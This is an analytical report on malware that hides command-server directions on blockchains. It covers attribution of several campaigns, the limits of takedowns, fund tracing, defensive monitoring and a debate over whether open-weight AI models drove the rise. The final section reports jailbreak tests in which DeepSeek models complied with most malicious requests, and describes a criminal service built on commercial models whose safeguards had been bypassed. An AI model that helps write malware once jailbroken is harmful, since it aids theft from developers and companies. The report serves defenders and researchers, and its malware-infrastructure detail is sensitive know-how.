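| Case | Apparent purpose | Blockchains | Public basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC5342 | Theft of cryptocurrency, and espionage | BNB Smart Chain, Ethereum, Tron, Aptos | Google's firm judgement that the group is North Korean, with few details; traced money in a similar campaign |
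| Suspected Iranian operation | Unknown, though an intelligence ministry suggests espionage | Bitcoin | Chainalysis's suspicion of a link to the ministry; no supporting evidence in press accounts |
| Polygon rental service | Income from renting out malware | Polygon | The operators' language, and one wallet that manages several contracts |
| UNC5142 | Profit from spreading password stealers | BNB Smart Chain | Shared code and wallets; no country or person named |

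The choice of chain is weak evidence of who the attacker is. A North Korean group and ordinary criminals have both used BNB Smart Chain, and both UNC5342 and the makers of KREMLIN have used Ethereum. The summary line of Udinmwen's article lists Bitcoin, BNB Chain and Polygon, one from each of the three cases that 채 describes, but that does not make them Iranian, North Korean and Russian chains. Fees are more likely than nationality to influence the choice, at least for smart contracts, and an operator who finds one network too expensive can move to another.

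Purpose is a better guide, though UNC5342 both spies and steals. Most governments that hack for intelligence have little use for a developer's cryptocurrency, but North Korea has a use for it, and the group's malware that steals from a developer's wallet can also give access to an employer's network. It is therefore hard to tell why the group attacked a particular victim. A theft from a small crypto company may have been the whole aim, or an extra gain from an operation mainly meant to collect information.

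Chainalysis told Bloomberg that growing state involvement was making these attacks more sophisticated, as Claims Journal reported. Comparing UNC5342 with UNC5142 only partly supports this claim. Google's researchers dated UNC5142's system of three contracts to November 2024, three months before they first saw UNC5342 use the method. The basic technique came from criminals, who had been changing server addresses through Bitcoin since at least 2016. UNC5342's use of several chains looks like an advance, and its fake interviews take far more work than a false browser update, but the campaign used the interviews before it used blockchains.

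Two of the four attributions name a government, and the one to North Korea is the stronger. UNC5142 is at least as well documented, but only in terms of what the group did. The published evidence in the Polygon case links contracts to a business but doesn't show who owns it or who rents from it. The attribution to Iran is the hardest to assess because it is the most specific, naming a particular ministry, and has the least published evidence. Chainalysis may well have good evidence that it has not released or that the press left out.

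These differences affect the estimate that state-linked groups make about two-thirds of new writes. To calculate that share, Chainalysis had to classify each campaign as state-linked or not, and all the writes from a campaign classified as state-linked count toward the share, even if the link is only suspected. If the operators who wrote to the Nakamoto address turned out to be criminals, none of their writes would count toward it. The press accounts don't give the number of writes for any single group, so they don't show how much the share would change.

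## Why the stored material is hard to take down

Defenders usually stop malware by getting a hosting company or another provider to shut part of it down, but no company or authority can simply delete what is stored on a blockchain. This protects all the groups in these reports, although their aims and victims differ.

### An ordinary takedown

An ordinary takedown, as Raghuprasad describes it, begins when a security researcher, or someone cleaning up after an attack, identifies the command server's numerical address or domain name and reports it. The hosting company can then null-route the numerical address, discarding all traffic sent to it, so that nothing can reach the server even if it is still running. If the malware looks for a domain name, the registrar can suspend the name under its abuse rules. Neither company needs a court order, because each is enforcing its own terms. The police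 can also ask a court to order the seizure of the server or the domain, which helps when a company won't cooperate.

Security firms don't have to wait for the host or registrar. They add the server's address to their products' blocklists, which cuts the malware off from its server on many customers' machines at about the same time. Machines without these products stay connected until the host or registrar acts.

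Defenders who gain control of a domain can also point it at their own server, which is called sinkholing. Infected machines then connect to that server instead of the attacker's. The defenders can count the machines, work out which organisations own them and send warnings. The malware is still on every machine, but its operator can't reach it through that domain.

Attackers have made this process harder before, and defenders have usually caught up. When malware began generating its own domain names, Raghuprasad says, analysts worked out the formulas and prepared to redirect the names before the attackers used them. Other botnets had no central server, and infected machines passed commands directly to each other. One of these botnets, Sality, lasted 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its survival to that design.

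The authorities shut Sality down around the beginning of September 2026, partly by familiar means. The botnet had no central server to seize, but it had other parts that they could reach. According to *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (Kitson, 2026), US agencies including the FBI seized its US-based domain names, while analysts from the security firm CrowdStrike helped to cut off the infected computers.

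### Which steps fail on a blockchain

Suppose the malware instead gets its server's address from a smart contract. Researchers can still identify the contract, but no hosting company can take it down, because every computer that keeps a full copy of the blockchain has the contract. If the owner of one of those computers unplugged it, the contract would still be available from the others.

Contracts have no registrar either. The network's software generates each contract's address, and nobody rents it out or renews it. A court can order a company to hand over a domain, but no single company can comply with an order to delete an entry from a public blockchain.

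Sinkholing also fails. It requires defenders to change the directions that infected machines follow, and Kojusner and colleagues point out that usually only a contract's owner can easily alter what it holds. The owner is whoever holds the contract's secret key. A registrar can take away a criminal's domain without the criminal's consent, but normally nobody can reassign a contract that way.

Blocklists still work, but less precisely than they do against a criminal's own domain. An infected machine typically reads the blockchain through a company's server that legitimate software also uses, so blocking the server cuts off legitimate users too.

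"Taking down" can mean erasing the stored material, stopping infected machines from reading it, or disabling the rest of the operation. The reports often don't distinguish between these. The summary of Chainalysis's report describes the hidden instructions as "nearly impossible to seize or take down". A few lines later it calls blockchains databases that "cannot be taken offline", then says attackers can use them to survive seizures of domains and servers. The first two statements concern stored data, but the last concerns keeping a campaign running, which requires more than a record that nobody can erase.

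### Erasing the record

Erasing an old entry is nearly impossible because the computers that maintain the blockchain reject any altered copy. Most of the network would have to adopt new software that accepted the change.

Networks have made exceptional changes when far more was at stake than a piece of malware. In 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund called The DAO, most of Ethereum's users adopted software that moved the stolen coins to a contract from which investors could recover their money. A minority refused and kept running the original version as a separate network, Ethereum Classic. Even this change only reassigned the coins and left the thief's transactions in the record.

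A public blockchain can be stopped, at least when the operators of the computers that approve new blocks are few and willing. In October 2022, after a thief exploited a bridge (a service for moving coins between blockchains), the operators of BNB Smart Chain halted the network for several hours at the request of the team behind the chain. But a halt prevents new entries without removing old ones, which anybody with a copy of the chain can still read. It also stops every other user's payments, which would be a drastic way to interrupt one malware campaign.

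As a milder step, the computers that approve blocks can leave out new transactions from particular accounts. After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from, in August 2022, many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks left out transactions involving it. Others still included them, so the transactions went through but tended to take longer. Similar refusals could delay an attacker's updates but would not affect code or directions already on the blockchain.

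The organisation behind a blockchain, usually a foundation or company that develops its software, can't delete a contract from the machines other people use to run the network. It can release a new version of the software and urge them to install it, or ask them to halt the network, as in the BNB case. Kojusner and colleagues describe contacting companies that supply blockchain data, but they mention no request to the organisations behind Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain. They may have contacted those who could help fastest.

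Often only the attacker can change the stored material. If a contract lets its owner update its contents, police who obtained the owner's key could replace a server's address with a harmless one. This would protect the owners of infected machines almost as well as erasing the address. Police could not do this with code stored in an ordinary transaction, because even the sender cannot edit it afterwards.

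### Blocking access to it

Most software does not keep its own copy of a blockchain. It gets the data from a node provider, a company that lets software read the chain through its servers, or from a data service, which supplies the same data in a more convenient form. Kojusner and colleagues found that both UNC5342 and UNC5142 depended on such intermediaries. UNC5142's code contacted a computer run by a third party on the BNB Smart Chain network, while UNC5342's malware used data services, which are one step further removed from the chain.

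This is why they judge such operations "not unstoppable". Anyone can use the blockchain, but the malware reaches it through companies that can choose whom they serve. These companies can watch for suspicious traffic, suspend an account or block requests. If a company can identify requests for a malicious contract, it can refuse those and still answer all others.

Google's researchers contacted the services that UNC5342 was using. Some acted quickly, but several others did not respond. The researchers called this indifference a significant concern because it could help the technique spread.

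Google did not say how many companies it approached, what the helpful ones did or whether fewer machines collected the malware afterwards. UNC5342's malware queried several services at once, probably to get the material even if one failed, so action by only some of them may have achieved little. Google's account is still the most direct public evidence of how intermediaries behave when someone reports a dead drop to them, and it is mixed. It shows that some companies can act, but a researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the company disagrees, lacks the staff or never read the message.

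Domain fronting is an earlier method of hiding malware traffic, in which malware appears to contact a reputable site while its messages go to a different destination on the same delivery network. Raghuprasad reports that large cloud companies and network carriers mostly ended the practice by requiring the two destinations to match. They could apply that rule to everyone without identifying criminals. A node provider has a harder task because a request for a malicious contract looks like a request for any other, so someone must first identify the malicious contracts.

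Block explorers, which are websites that display blockchain data, can attach a warning to a contract. BscScan, the main one for BNB Smart Chain, has done this, and Kojusner and colleagues reproduce one of its warnings. They add that the malicious activity can continue despite the warning. The warning is meant for people viewing BscScan's page and does not reach an infected machine that gets the contract's contents from elsewhere.

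A warning label on a block explorer's website helps investigators looking up an unfamiliar contract. But some explorers also supply data to other people's software, and UNC5342 fetched its Ethereum material through several of them. In principle, an explorer could warn visitors about an account while still delivering the account's stored code to malware. To prevent that, it would have to block the data too.

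Network defenders, the people who protect a company's or agency's computers, can act without anyone's cooperation, but only on the machines they manage. For companies that use Chrome, Google's researchers suggest blocking known malicious sites and the addresses of any blockchain nodes that threat intelligence has identified as used by attackers. They also recommend blocking downloads of risky file types, such as Windows programs. If Chrome updates automatically, companies can teach employees that a request to update it by hand is always a scam.

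The last two measures interrupt the fake-update attack when a visitor has to download and run something, and they don't involve the blockchain. They would probably do less to protect the software developers whom UNC5342 targets with coding tests. Google sells the browser-management product it recommends here, although other products can enforce similar rules. Raghuprasad thinks fixed lists of domains are no longer enough and wants defenders to watch for unusual blockchain look-ups too.

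### The cost of blocking everything

A cruder option is to block all traffic to and from blockchains. According to 채, Chainalysis considers this unrealistic because it would also cut off cryptocurrency wallets, exchanges and decentralised finance (lending and trading services that run on smart contracts).

The strength of this objection depends on who does the blocking. An internet provider that blocked every blockchain service would stop its customers from using money they lawfully own. A government that required all providers to do so would in effect close much of the country's crypto industry to hinder a little over 15 campaigns, by Chainalysis's count. The harm would fall mostly on people with no connection to the campaigns.

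If no one at a dental practice needs a blockchain for work, the practice can block the known services on its office computers with almost no disruption. Doing so would have stopped some malware of the kind described here from retrieving its instructions. A crypto exchange can't do the same without closing its business, and a software company may have one team that needs access and fifty people who don't. Chainalysis's objection is a convincing argument against a general ban, but it isn't a reason for every employer to allow these connections.

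Blocking can keep malware from fetching new code or instructions, but even a broad block doesn't remove malware that is already running or recover stolen passwords.

### Disabling the rest of the operation

The attacks in these reports use blockchains for one task and rely on ordinary services for most of the rest. UNC5342's malware sent stolen passwords to an ordinary server and a private Telegram chat, according to Kojusner and colleagues. A hosting company can cut off the server, and Telegram can close the chat.

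More recent cases have the same weakness. In *Using public blockchains for malware command and control*, an episode of Cisco's podcast Talos Takes, the host describes Overlord, a remote-control program used by a group that Talos suspects is aligned with North Korea. Overlord finds the web addresses of its servers on the Solana blockchain. Nobody can remove those addresses, but somebody can disconnect the servers they lead to. The operators can then post the address of another server.

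The routes attackers use to reach new victims can also be shut down. LinkedIn can close a false recruiter's account, GitHub can delete a poisoned coding project, and npm can withdraw a malicious package. The owner of a hacked WordPress site can remove the injected code so that visitors no longer see the false notice. Cleanup is slow in UNC5142's case, with about 14,000 affected pages, but it doesn't require changing anything on a blockchain.

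A dead drop helps an attacker keep control of existing victims much more than it helps to find new ones. Chainalysis includes the removal of code repositories among the disruptions that attackers can survive by using dead drops, but this is true only for machines that are already infected, which can keep reading their directions after GitHub deletes the project that infected them. The deletion still prevents new job candidates from downloading that project.

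Chainalysis claims, as 채 reports, that neutralising UNC5342's operation would require action on Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain at once. That fairly describes how hard it would be to break the look-up route, but the operation also can't infect developers without its fake recruiters and their coding tests, which are not on any of the three blockchains.

### The Glassworm takedown

The best public test of these arguments is the disruption of Glassworm, a botnet that had targeted software developers since at least early 2025. Its operators spread malware through code editor add-ons, npm and Python packages, and more than 300 GitHub projects that they altered using stolen credentials. They put the addresses of their command servers in Solana transactions. According to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*, earlier reports had suggested that this made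 the botnet unkillable.

CrowdStrike took the botnet down on 26 May 2026 with help from Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on internet threats. The malware used four channels: Solana, the file-sharing network BitTorrent, the titles of Google Calendar events, and rented servers that delivered its final programs. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, the partners had to hit all four at once because the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild. Infected machines then lost contact with the operators and began contacting a harmless address run by CrowdStrike. Companies can look for that address in their network records to check for infections.

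The defenders sinkholed the botnet, as in an ordinary takedown, even though some of its directions were on a blockchain. CrowdStrike does not claim to have erased anything from Solana, and it names nobody from the Solana network among its partners. Its post says that the blockchain channel "cannot be taken offline through conventional means". The qualifier "through conventional means", which Chainalysis's version omits, makes the statement much easier to defend.

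It is unclear how CrowdStrike dealt with the Solana channel. The company reported a "takeover" of several Solana wallets, and iTnews asked whether this meant obtaining the private keys but published no explanation. If CrowdStrike did obtain the keys, it could have posted new directions in the operators' place, which would fit with infected machines now contacting its address. It might instead have redirected the machines through one of the other channels. The method matters for future cases because defenders can't count on obtaining an attacker's keys.

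Most of the evidence for the operation's success comes from CrowdStrike, the company that carried it out. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* attributes its account to CrowdStrike. Shadowserver's chief executive, Piotr Kijewski, told CyberScoop that his organisation had helped with some analysis and data sharing but that the work was mostly CrowdStrike's. His statement confirms Shadowserver's part in the operation but doesn't independently verify how many machines the botnet's operators lost.

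CrowdStrike presents the case as proof that defenders can cripple criminal operations "without requiring years of judicial process". It also credits law enforcement authority, without naming an agency. The defenders' operation seems to have depended on good preparation and on platforms willing to help. Google was unusually well placed to help because the attackers were using its calendar.

The takedown in May did not end the threat from this type of malware. On 2 October 2026, a little over four months later, Boychenko (2026) reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* two malicious add-ons for the code editor VS Code, in a cluster linked to Glassworm. The add-ons were themes, which change the editor's colours, and the cluster had thousands of installations across two marketplaces. This is not evidence that the operators regained the machines they lost in May, and the link does not necessarily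 mean that the same people were responsible. But developers were again installing malware connected with a botnet that defenders had disconnected, this time from marketplaces whose owners can delete an add-on at any time.

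## What the permanent record gives investigators and defenders

Attackers can't remove their entries from a blockchain either, so every version of the directions they leave for their malware survives, with the date and time of each change. When criminals give up an ordinary server, the hosting company normally wipes it and rents it out again, and the past destinations of a domain name survive only if somebody logged them at the time. Netskope found that the operators of ChainDrop, the malware in the August 2026 attack on npm, had emptied the contract that stored the destination for stolen data, but anyone with a full history of Ethereum can still read its earlier contents.

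Every change also requires a fee, paid from a wallet, which is an account from which its owner signs transactions. The wallet's coins usually come from another wallet or an exchange. The record includes that earlier payment too, and often the ones before it, so an investigator can start from a piece of malicious code and trace back the money used to store it. According to Claims Journal, Chainalysis said this history lets investigators map an attacker's infrastructure and connect campaigns that would otherwise look unrelated.

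Defenders can also use new entries as they appear. The malware has to be able to read these entries, so researchers who have worked out how one copy does it can usually read them too. When the operator posts the address of a new command server, defenders can add it to blocklists the same day.

### One Solana address in three investigations

On 13 and 14 March 2026, three security firms published separate findings about malware aimed at programmers. Aikido Security found it in npm packages and at least 151 GitHub projects, Socket in 72 add-ons for code editors, and Step Security in hundreds of Python projects. Aikido and Socket recognised the Glassworm botnet, but Step Security named its discovery ForceMemo. The attackers had disguised the Python code differently and got it into the projects by another route.

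OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* describes how its researchers decoded samples and found the same Solana address behind all three sets of attacks. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that the shared Solana infrastructure pointed to Glassworm's operator.

In this case, investigators could have suspected a connection without the blockchain, because the three sets of attacks also shared a command server. The Solana record added a history of the operators' directions, which they had changed 49 times between 27 November 2025 and 13 March 2026, or about once every two days. Step Security dated the first Python attacks to 8 March, when the Solana address had already been in use for more than three months.

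OpenSourceMalware's researchers first suspected North Korea, because two campaigns they attributed to that country also poisoned GitHub projects and used blockchains. They then found that the malware was different and that it shut itself down on computers set up for Russian users, so they decided the operators were probably Russian. CrowdStrike also thinks the operators are likely to be in Russia, but warns that "No single indicator is proof on its own". Other criminals can copy a language check, and Russian comments in the code may come from an AI tool.

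OpenSourceMalware also calls the operation "unofficially state-aligned", which the evidence doesn't support. Criminals often spare victims in their own country to avoid trouble with the local police, and they can do that without any arrangement with the government.

### Crystal Intelligence follows the fees

The most detailed public example of this kind of tracing is *Cross-Chain TxDataHiding Crypto Heist* (Smart and Sovershennyi, 2025), the financial part of Crystal Intelligence's investigation with Ransom-ISAC. The analysts started with two Tron wallets whose transactions pointed infected machines to malicious material on BNB Smart Chain.

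Both wallets had received their fee money from the same source. That source led the analysts to a third Tron wallet with many more pointers. They found 52 pointers in all, and every one led to material from a single wallet on BNB Smart Chain. That wallet's funder had also sent money through a bridge to the Tron fee payer, so one source had funded both halves of the operation.

The wallet they reached on BNB Smart Chain is the one Kojusner and colleagues list as the owner of UNC5342's smart contract. This connects the two investigations far more firmly than the resemblance between their methods. It also helps explain why Google and Chainalysis found the group on partly different blockchains. Most of the Tron activity began in early June 2025, four months before Google published its report, so the group was probably already using Tron alongside the chains Google described.

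Smart and Sovershennyi traced the original funding further back, through Ethereum and a smaller network called Aurora, to a payment from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2021. The public trail stopped there. An exchange pools its customers' coins and records who owns them in its own books, so the blockchain doesn't show which customer made a withdrawal. The exchange may know, and the police can ask it, but the analysts don't name the exchange or report any reply from it.

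Several other wallets had also sat unused for long periods before the campaign. Crystal Intelligence takes this as evidence of "multi-year operational planning". But the operators might have found a use for old balances, or acquired the wallets from someone else.

Analysts found the link to North Korea by tracing where the fee payer's money went. Some of it had moved to another wallet, which received more than 25,000 USDT (a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar) between October 2024 and April 2025. Payments from that wallet crossed between blockchains and eventually led to several addresses that investigators had connected with North Korean thefts. A separate trail of payments led to a wallet that had dealt with Huione, Xinbi Guarantee and BlackU, which the analysts call known hubs for North Korean money. Dealing with such services is weaker evidence than receiving a payment directly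 from a thief.

Unnamed "collateral sources" also told the analysts that someone had used one of the wallets through an internet address in Vladivostok. The address belongs to TransTeleCom, a large Russian telecommunications company that has provided a connection to North Korea since 2017. This fits the attribution, but the company also has many Russian customers. Nobody can check the claim on a blockchain, because transactions don't record the sender's internet address.

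In an account published nine days after the technical report, Crystal Intelligence says the attribution came from tracing funds backwards, although that trail ended at the exchange. The company describes "direct financial relationships" with North Korean operations and names the theft from the exchange Bybit. The technical report says only that the money "eventually" led to addresses connected with thefts it does not name.

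The two accounts also disagree about mixers, services that pool coins from many people to hide the coins' origin. The technical report found none, while a chart in the company's article shows a mixing service receiving roughly $1,550, or 1.9% of about $81,500. The amount is small, but the disagreement matters because the technical report treats the absence of mixers as a sign of the attackers' confidence.

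Some of the material the analysts found had no obvious purpose, including a chest X-ray, an invented medical report, a fake contract and an audio recording. Smart and Sovershennyi thought these might be tests, a crude attempt at misdirection or part of a hacking game, and said they had low confidence in their preferred explanation. Crystal Intelligence's article states flatly that the files were tests.

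Smart and Sovershennyi write that they can "conclusively" attribute the attack to North Korean entities, shortly after admitting that the case raises more questions than it answers. Their financial evidence alone supports only the narrower conclusion that some of the operators' money ended up in the same places as money from North Korean thefts. Google's judgement about who owns the shared wallet makes the attribution more convincing, but most of the evidence for that judgement remains private.

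The analysts also used the BNB Smart Chain entries to compile a dated list of seven command servers that the malware had used between June and November 2025. Defenders could use this list without knowing who was responsible. The three oldest servers appeared less often after Ransom-ISAC published the first two parts of the investigation. Publication may have led the operators to replace them, but it didn't stop the campaign, since two of the newer servers first appeared in November.

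### Why a wallet does not identify its owner

Magee and colleagues found two sets of UNC5142 contracts on BNB Smart Chain and wanted to know whether one group controlled both. The contracts in the two sets started out identical. On 18 February 2025, somebody created the second set and added money to the wallet that ran the first. On 3 March, the operators updated both sets.

The main wallets behind the two sets had also received money from the same intermediary wallet, which was associated with the exchange OKX. The researchers warned that a link of this kind "requires caution" if it is the only evidence. If two strangers withdraw coins from the same exchange, both payments may come from the exchange's shared wallet, so the strangers appear on the blockchain to have the same backer.

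Identical code isn't conclusive either, because anyone can copy a public contract. But two unrelated groups would be unlikely to have the same code, source of funds and dates of important changes. Google's researchers concluded that one group very probably controlled both sets.

Signing a transaction requires the wallet's secret key, but the blockchain doesn't show who used it. Several people in a team may have the key, or a thief may have copied it. In a rental business like the one on Polygon, the wallet that pays for an update may belong to the supplier, while a customer chooses the victims. To identify a person, investigators need other evidence, such as an exchange's identity checks or a seized computer.

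Blaming a government is harder still. Even if investigators identify the person who paid to store the malware, the payment doesn't show whether that person was working for a state, selling to one or acting alone. The blockchain therefore helps most with questions about the operation itself, such as when it began, which contracts belong together and how often the operators changed them.

### Watching for unexpected traffic

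Investigators can trace an attacker's payments only after somebody has found the malware, and an organisation has to find it on its own computers. The blockchain does not record the malware's look-ups, but they are visible on the organisation's network, and Raghuprasad advises defenders to monitor it for unexpected requests to blockchain services.

Monitoring a network for requests to blockchain services can reveal malware as it checks for its next instructions, even when the command server is too new to be on any blocklist. This method best suits organisations with little reason to use a blockchain. If a hospital payroll computer starts making such requests, the security team can ask its user about them and examine the machine if the user can't explain them adequately. The method won't catch malware that gets its instructions another way, and it may come too late to prevent the first theft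 of passwords.

Elastic's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection* (2026), an alert rule for Macs, comes with a guide that lists harmless reasons for contacting a blockchain. Wallet programs and browser extensions do so to display balances, developers to test software, and marketplaces for digital collectibles to check ownership. Elastic used generative AI to write the guide, then reviewed it, and advises users to check it against their own circumstances.

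These exceptions make up much of the ordinary work at a crypto firm. If 600 of an exchange's 1,000 computers contact blockchain services every day and one more does so because of malware, an alert based only on the destination would flag 601 machines. At a hospital with 1,000 computers, one of them infected and five used by employees with crypto wallets, the same alert would flag six, which a security team could check in a morning.

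Netskope also warns that alerts based on destination alone "drown in false positives" and recommends checking which program made the request. That is sensible advice for a crypto firm, which can list the programs and machines that are supposed to read blockchains and investigate any others that do. The firm needs to update the list regularly, or each new project will trigger alerts.

The type of program that sends a request helps investigators decide what to check first, but it doesn't settle whether the request is malicious. Netskope goes too far when it says that a request from something other than a browser confirms malware, and that the same request from a browser or wallet is harmless. Elastic's list includes developers, whose test programs often run outside a browser. In the UNC5142 attacks, the malicious code on hacked websites contacted BNB Smart Chain from visitors' browsers.

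### Examining memory on a suspect machine

Raghuprasad also recommends examining a machine's memory, which temporarily holds the data of running programs. Malware can load encrypted directions straight into memory, so a search of saved files may find nothing. In some of UNC5142's attacks from early 2025 onwards, the final malware was decrypted only in memory.

Examining a machine's memory can catch a program that hides itself on disk, and may recover the address of its command server, which other defenders can then block. This method suits organisations that have an incident-response team or can hire one, and it works best on machines already under suspicion for other reasons. Staff should avoid restarting such a machine before a specialist has copied its memory, because a restart normally wipes the contents.

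Crypto firms may find this method more useful than network alerts, since it can help distinguish a company's own trading program from malware that contacts the same service. It will still produce false alarms, because lawful programs also decrypt data in memory and wallet programs normally hold blockchain data there. A person has to interpret the results, which makes the method too slow and expensive for routine use on every computer.

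### Restricting what browsers can do

Google's advice for companies that manage their employees' Chrome browsers aims to prevent infection. Kojusner and colleagues call blocking downloads of dangerous file types "the most direct and effective way to stop the attack". This block can stop someone from saving a fake browser update, and it suits offices where the IT department installs all the software. In a software company, it would also block many legitimate installers, so some staff would need exceptions.

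A browser's download rule would probably not apply to the malware from UNC5142's later notices, because the group used them to persuade visitors to run commands that fetched it outside the browser. Automatic updates and the staff training that goes with them counter the group's older fake-update trick, but not these notices.

Companies can also turn on the strictest mode of Google's Safe Browsing, which uses current threat information to warn people about fraudulent sites and harmful downloads. It could catch a hacked site whatever pretext is used in its notice, if Google has already identified the site or the file. It suits almost any office, including crypto firms, because it doesn't treat blockchain traffic as suspicious in itself, though it may flag some harmless sites and files by mistake.

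Browser settings offer less protection to the developers UNC5342 targets, because they often fetch code with other tools. These developers are safer if they open unfamiliar coding tests only on a separate machine that holds no passwords, wallets or company files.

### Evidence that the measures work

No public study appears to have measured how many real infections any of these measures finds or prevents in blockchain cases, or how many false alarms it causes. Elastic labels its rule "Noise: Low" but gives no test results. The case for the measures is that if malware has to contact a blockchain service, defenders who monitor that contact have a chance to notice it. Independent tests would be particularly useful because the advice comes from security vendors.

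The address that infected machines have contacted since the Glassworm takedown is a more precise indicator of infection than blockchain traffic. Ordinary software has no reason to contact it, so even a crypto exchange can search for it without getting hundreds of innocent matches. However, it can reveal only Glassworm infections. CrowdStrike also argues that detection after the fact isn't enough for attacks through software packages, because the malware can install itself within seconds.

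A fair test of traffic monitoring would include at least one ordinary office and one crypto firm. The testers would place harmless imitations of known malware among normal activity, then count how many the system detected and how many legitimate programs it flagged. Results from the office alone would be poor evidence of how well the system works at the crypto firm, where lawful blockchain traffic is constant.

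## Whether AI models caused the rise

Chainalysis dates the 440% rise from the mid-2025 launch of capable Chinese open-weight models that, it says, "place no restrictions on generating malicious code". According to Bloomberg, Chainalysis argues that these models let hackers carry out attacks on a larger scale. International Business Times' *Hackers Are Hiding More Malware Instructions On Blockchains* (2026) makes a similar argument, that the models "lowered technical barriers for attackers".

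### The case for AI

It is plausible that AI models caused the rise, because they are good at routine programming and a malware author who has used only ordinary servers has to learn something new before moving to a blockchain. Without a model's help, an inexperienced criminal might have given up, while an experienced team would mainly have taken longer.

Open-weight models also appeal to malicious developers because nobody can cut off a person who runs a downloaded model privately, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Google can block customers who misuse their AI services. A person with a downloaded model can modify it or remove its safeguards. "This gives malicious developers greater control over the model and more privacy," Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the cybersecurity consultancy TitanHex, told Bloomberg, as Claims Journal reported.

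Kamluk's point explains why an attacker might choose such a model, but it isn't evidence that the people writing to blockchains did so. If they did, it would be hard to document, because no AI company would have a record of it. The lack of direct evidence therefore counts less against Chainalysis's explanation than it would if the firm had blamed a commercial service.

Attackers around the world seem to have adopted DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight Chinese model, within weeks of its release in January 2025, according to the security firm Arctic Wolf. The firm collected 22,331 files from February 2025 to February 2026 that matched its rules for spotting AI involvement in malware. Analysts examined a subset by hand, and more than half of those files had names beginning with "deepseek".

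The dates fit Chainalysis's account poorly, however. If attackers needed only a free and capable Chinese model, malicious writes should have started rising early in 2025, after R1's release, but Chainalysis still counted an average of about two a day then. Perhaps R1 wasn't good enough at programming and the models released that summer were. Or perhaps attackers needed a few months to put R1 to use, but allowing for a delay would make almost any release date fit.

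### An association in time

Eric Jardine of Chainalysis described the link more cautiously than the report's summary did. He told the crypto news site Cointelegraph that the firm had found a "clear point-in-time association" between the models' release and the rise, but could not prove that the attackers had used the models.

Such an association is weak evidence, because the 440% figure would be the same whatever event Chainalysis had used to mark the middle of 2025. For instance, Smart and Sovershennyi found that most of the North Korean activity they traced on Tron began in early June of that year. An analyst could truthfully say that malicious writes had risen by roughly 440% since North Korean hackers expanded onto Tron, and readers would probably infer a different cause.

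Most headlines made stronger claims than Jardine did. In Claims Journal's headline for the Bloomberg article, AI "fuels" the surge, and in the headline of Udinmwen's article, the models had "pushed" attacks up. International Business Times wrote that AI "has helped drive" the increase, which allows for other causes but still treats AI as one. The full headline of Uko's article, which described open-weight models as "linked to" an increase, was closest to Jardine's position.

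The reporters got the causal claim from Chainalysis. The company chose the models' launch as its starting point and put it in the summary, and it treated the models' role as a fact in its statement to Bloomberg about larger-scale attacks. Neither the summary nor the statement gave readers a reason to expect Jardine's caveat.

### Tests of the "no restrictions" claim

The summary does not name the models. Several Chinese companies released capable open-weight models in the summer of 2025, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and their safeguards may differ. The best-known public tests of such safeguards were of DeepSeek's models.

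The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. Its testers gave models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update from May 2025, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

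Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had earlier used an automated jailbreak to test the original R1 on 50 harmful requests, some about cybercrime. It blocked none of them. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed to block 96%, so weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese models.

These results support a milder claim than Chainalysis's. The testers used jailbreaks because the models have some safeguards, so "no restrictions", taken literally, is wrong for DeepSeek. It would be fair to say that its restrictions are easy to defeat. The difference may matter little in practice to a determined attacker, especially one who can alter the model. However, both tests covered many kinds of harmful request, and neither measured whether a model could produce working malware, let alone malware that uses a blockchain.

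### The models attackers choose

Weak safeguards could explain the rise only if attackers preferred these models to the alternatives, and several reports from the same period suggest that most did not. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), based partly on discussions in criminal forums, reports that attackers of all skill levels were interested in running open models themselves to avoid moderation and account bans, but complained about the results. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models remained the practical choice even for people with openly malicious aims.

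Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported much the same in July, a year after the launches that Chainalysis points to. Hackers were still more likely to use Claude and other commercial models than open ones. Some may have used commercial models without knowing it. Google found that Xanthorox, an AI service sold on the criminal market as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

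The evidence closest to the blockchain cases concerns North Korea. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group that targets blockchain developers and steals cryptocurrency. Expel, the security firm that published the study, is highly confident that the group works for the North Korean state. According to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*, Expel saw the group using ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, throughout its operations. Both are American commercial products, although Cursor's users can choose among models from several companies.

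Expel regards this group as an offshoot of Famous Chollima, a larger North Korean operation. Trend Micro reports that Famous Chollima, which it calls Void Dokkaebi, has placed malware on Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain. Hackers from closely related teams have therefore used both AI and blockchains, which gives some support to the general idea that AI helped. This evidence supports Chainalysis's version less, because the AI product Expel could identify most clearly was ChatGPT. The two reports also do not establish that AI wrote the parts of the malware that read a blockchain.

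### Other explanations for the rise

At least four other developments could have raised the number of writes. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What analysts should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Open-weight AI models | Many new operators from the summer of 2025, including inexperienced ones, with traces of AI in their malware |
| Adoption by state groups | Most of the extra writes coming from a few well-organised operators, starting when each took up the method |
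| Rented services | Many contracts managed from a few wallets, with shared code but different victims |
| Imitation after publicity | A jump after October 2025, with newcomers copying designs that researchers had published |
| Better detection | Newly discovered campaigns that turn out to have begun before mid-2025 |

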